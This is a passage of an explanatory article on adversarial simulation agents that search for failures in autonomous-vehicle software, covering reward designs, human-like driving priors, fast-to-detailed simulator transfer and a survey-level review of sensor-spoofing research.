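| Time to collision | 290 | 222 | 4.63 m | 0.49 s |
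| Time left to brake | 256 | 162 | 5.57 m | 0.63 s |
| Braking needed | 290 | 205 | 6.86 m | 0.59 s |
| AuthSim's regions | 287 | 270 | 7.22 m | 0.75 s |

AuthSim's agent caused almost as many collisions as the most aggressive agents, and 94% of its collisions were valid. But the validity test is lenient enough to accept a crash in which the agent pulls in just ahead of the ego vehicle's bumper, and the times until impact suggest that such crashes still happen. An ego vehicle with 0.75 seconds until impact and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds has 0.45 seconds to brake, enough to slow down by only 1.8 m/s. AuthSim makes the cut-ins less extreme than the other rewards do, but in many of them a collision may still be nearly impossible to avoid.

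*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* compares the agent with human drivers instead. The researchers first trained a network to imitate drivers in recordings from a US highway and from a busy junction. They then rewarded the adversary both for danger and for behaving like the imitation:

$$R_t = R^{\text{adv}}_t + 0.02 \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D_t}{25}\right).$$

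$R^{\text{adv}}_t$ grows as the agent gets closer to the vehicle under test and includes 1 point for hitting it. $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's probabilities for different accelerations and steering angles differ from those of the imitation network. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

In 2,000 highway simulations for each version, human-like behaviour came at a clear cost in collisions:

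| Measure | Ordinary traffic | Danger only | Danger and naturalness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collisions with the vehicle under test | – | 62.84% | 42.17% |
| Agent's acceleration (m/s²) | −3.09 to 2.08 | −6.69 to 10.58 | −4.94 to 6.25 |
| Agent's steering (radians) | −0.73 to 0.72 | −3.38 to 3.15 | −1.64 to 1.58 |

The adversary lost about a third of its collisions. The researchers found that it no longer caused the strangest kinds, such as two cars backing into each other. (The 44% gain that they advertise is in a combined score for danger and naturalness, not in the number of failures found.)

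The remaining behaviour is still far from ordinary. The strongest acceleration is three times what the simulated traffic used, and if the steering figures are front-wheel angles, 1.6 radians is more than 90 degrees, which no normal car can manage. The small weight on naturalness may explain this, since the agent gets only as much reward for fifty steps (five seconds) of perfectly human driving as for a single collision. A developer could raise the weight or forbid accelerations and steering angles that real cars can't reach. Forbidding them seems better for physical limits, because a large enough reward for crashing can outweigh any penalty.

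Neither study measures how much the failure rate would fall if a simulated jaywalker had to behave realistically. Both trained simulated cars, and training a realistic pedestrian would require recordings of how people walk near traffic, including the few who step out without looking. Both also assume that the vehicle under test knows where the other cars are, so they don't address missed detections. A simulated pedestrian can walk naturally and still go undetected at a moment when no real detector would miss it.

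The developer therefore has to judge the movement and the miss together. *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Turlej, 2023) takes a step towards this with a search that generates both the paths of surrounding vehicles and matching patterns of perception error. In a reward, the developer could add the log-probability of each movement to the log-probability of a miss given the agent's position after that movement. A jaywalker would then lose few points for being missed behind a parked car but many for being missed in the middle of an empty road.

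### Starting in a fast simulator

A realistic simulator is also slow. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* saves time by finding a crash in a simple simulator and transferring it to a detailed one with the backward algorithm, which starts training about a second before the crash and then moves the starting point earlier.

The details of the crash can differ between the two simulators, because the agent can vary its actions during training. If the agent fails to cause a crash from five starting points in a row, the algorithm discards the original crash as a product of the simple simulator. This often happens early, when each run lasts only a few steps, so rejecting false alarms takes little computation.

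The researchers tested the method on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In four case studies, they changed one thing about the simple simulator at a time and counted the steps needed to find a collision:

| What the simple simulator lacks | Steps in the simple simulator | Detailed steps, new network | Detailed steps, network reused | Detailed steps without a head start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
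| Short time steps (0.5 s instead of 0.1 s) | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Precise positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| A tracker | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Simulated LiDAR | 100,000 | 6,330 | – | 135,000 |

The head start reduced the number of detailed steps to between 4.7% and 44.1% of the usual number. With the simulated LiDAR and the short time steps, the method took fewer steps in total, even counting those in the simple simulator. In every case, it also found more likely collisions. The results seem to come from one run per method, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but most of the reductions are too large for this to matter much.

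Reusing the network from the simple simulator saved the most steps when it worked. The researchers say that in other attempts the reused network found no collision but a new network did, so they recommend trying both.

As a final test, the researchers used DriveSim, a detailed simulator made by NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in the simple simulator, the agent needed 4,060 steps in DriveSim to find a collision. Those steps took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds each. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of an ordinary search would take more than four and a half days. They didn't run such a search in DriveSim, so the time saved there is unknown.

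None of these tests involved a missed pedestrian. The simple car-following formula from the earlier crosswalk experiments still controlled the car in DriveSim. In the LiDAR case study, the adversary could change the LiDAR's distance measurements, but the crash used as a starting point contained only the pedestrian's movements, with the measurement errors set to zero.

The method could still help check whether a real detector would produce a detection gap that caused a crash in the fast simulator. The developer would remove the missed-perception action, switch on the detector, and start the agent shortly before the gap. If the agent can move so that the detector loses track of it there, the crash no longer depends on an injected miss. If it can't, the developer has some reason to set the crash aside, though a longer search might have succeeded.

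The researchers warn that starting from the simple simulator's crashes can lead the search away from failures that occur only in the detailed one. This matters less for missed detections than for other errors, because an agent that can go undetected at any step can produce every pattern of missed detections that a real detector could. But the search would not find, for example, a crash caused by a reflection that the detector reports as a second pedestrian, unless the developer had included false detections among the errors the search can introduce.

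### Could an attacker use the trained agent?

A program that learns when a car should fail to see a pedestrian cannot by itself hide a real road user. An attacker would also need a physical means of fooling the car's sensors, and security researchers have studied several.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025. Their classification gives these totals:

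| Sensor attacked | Studies | Studies that include hiding attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Camera | 17 | 9 |
| LiDAR | 17 | 14 |
| Radar | 7 | 5 |
| Several sensors combined | 7 | 4 |

Hiding attacks are therefore well documented for single sensors, especially LiDAR. The methods include printed patterns, specially shaped objects, lasers and radio signals. However, Khan and colleagues define hiding as making a traffic sign disappear, but also use the label for attacks that remove vehicles from radar data, so it is unclear from the totals how many of the attacks would hide a pedestrian.

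There is much less evidence that these attacks work on the road. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and few of those cover different weather and lighting. Most LiDAR and radar attacks also require the attacker to know the internal details of the perception software. And fooling a detector doesn't always change how the car drives, as the stop-sign experiments showed.

Vehicles that combine several sensors are harder to attack, but researchers have tested this less. Several of the seven studies on combined sensors interfere with only one sensor. Khan and colleagues think many researchers recommend combining sensors as a defence without checking that it works.

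Motional's agent provides none of these means, because the simulator hides it from the car. The trained network contains no pattern to print or signal to send, and a person who copied the agent's movements on a real street would stay on the car's list. An attacker could learn from the agent when a miss would be most dangerous, but that is roughly when the car no longer has room to stop, which anyone can work out from the car's speed and braking distance.

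Khan and colleagues' own demonstration has the same limit. They made a perception system report a pedestrian who wasn't there by inserting a picture of one into the camera image and matching points into the LiDAR data. They state that the demonstration shows what would happen if an attacker could produce such data, but doesn't show that an attacker could produce it with real equipment.

If an agent trained against a real detector learned that a cyclist approaching at a certain angle goes undetected, a person could try the same thing. The attacker would have to ride in front of a moving car, which limits the appeal. But any cyclist could approach at that angle by chance, so the developer would have good reason to fix the fault before publishing the agent or its results.
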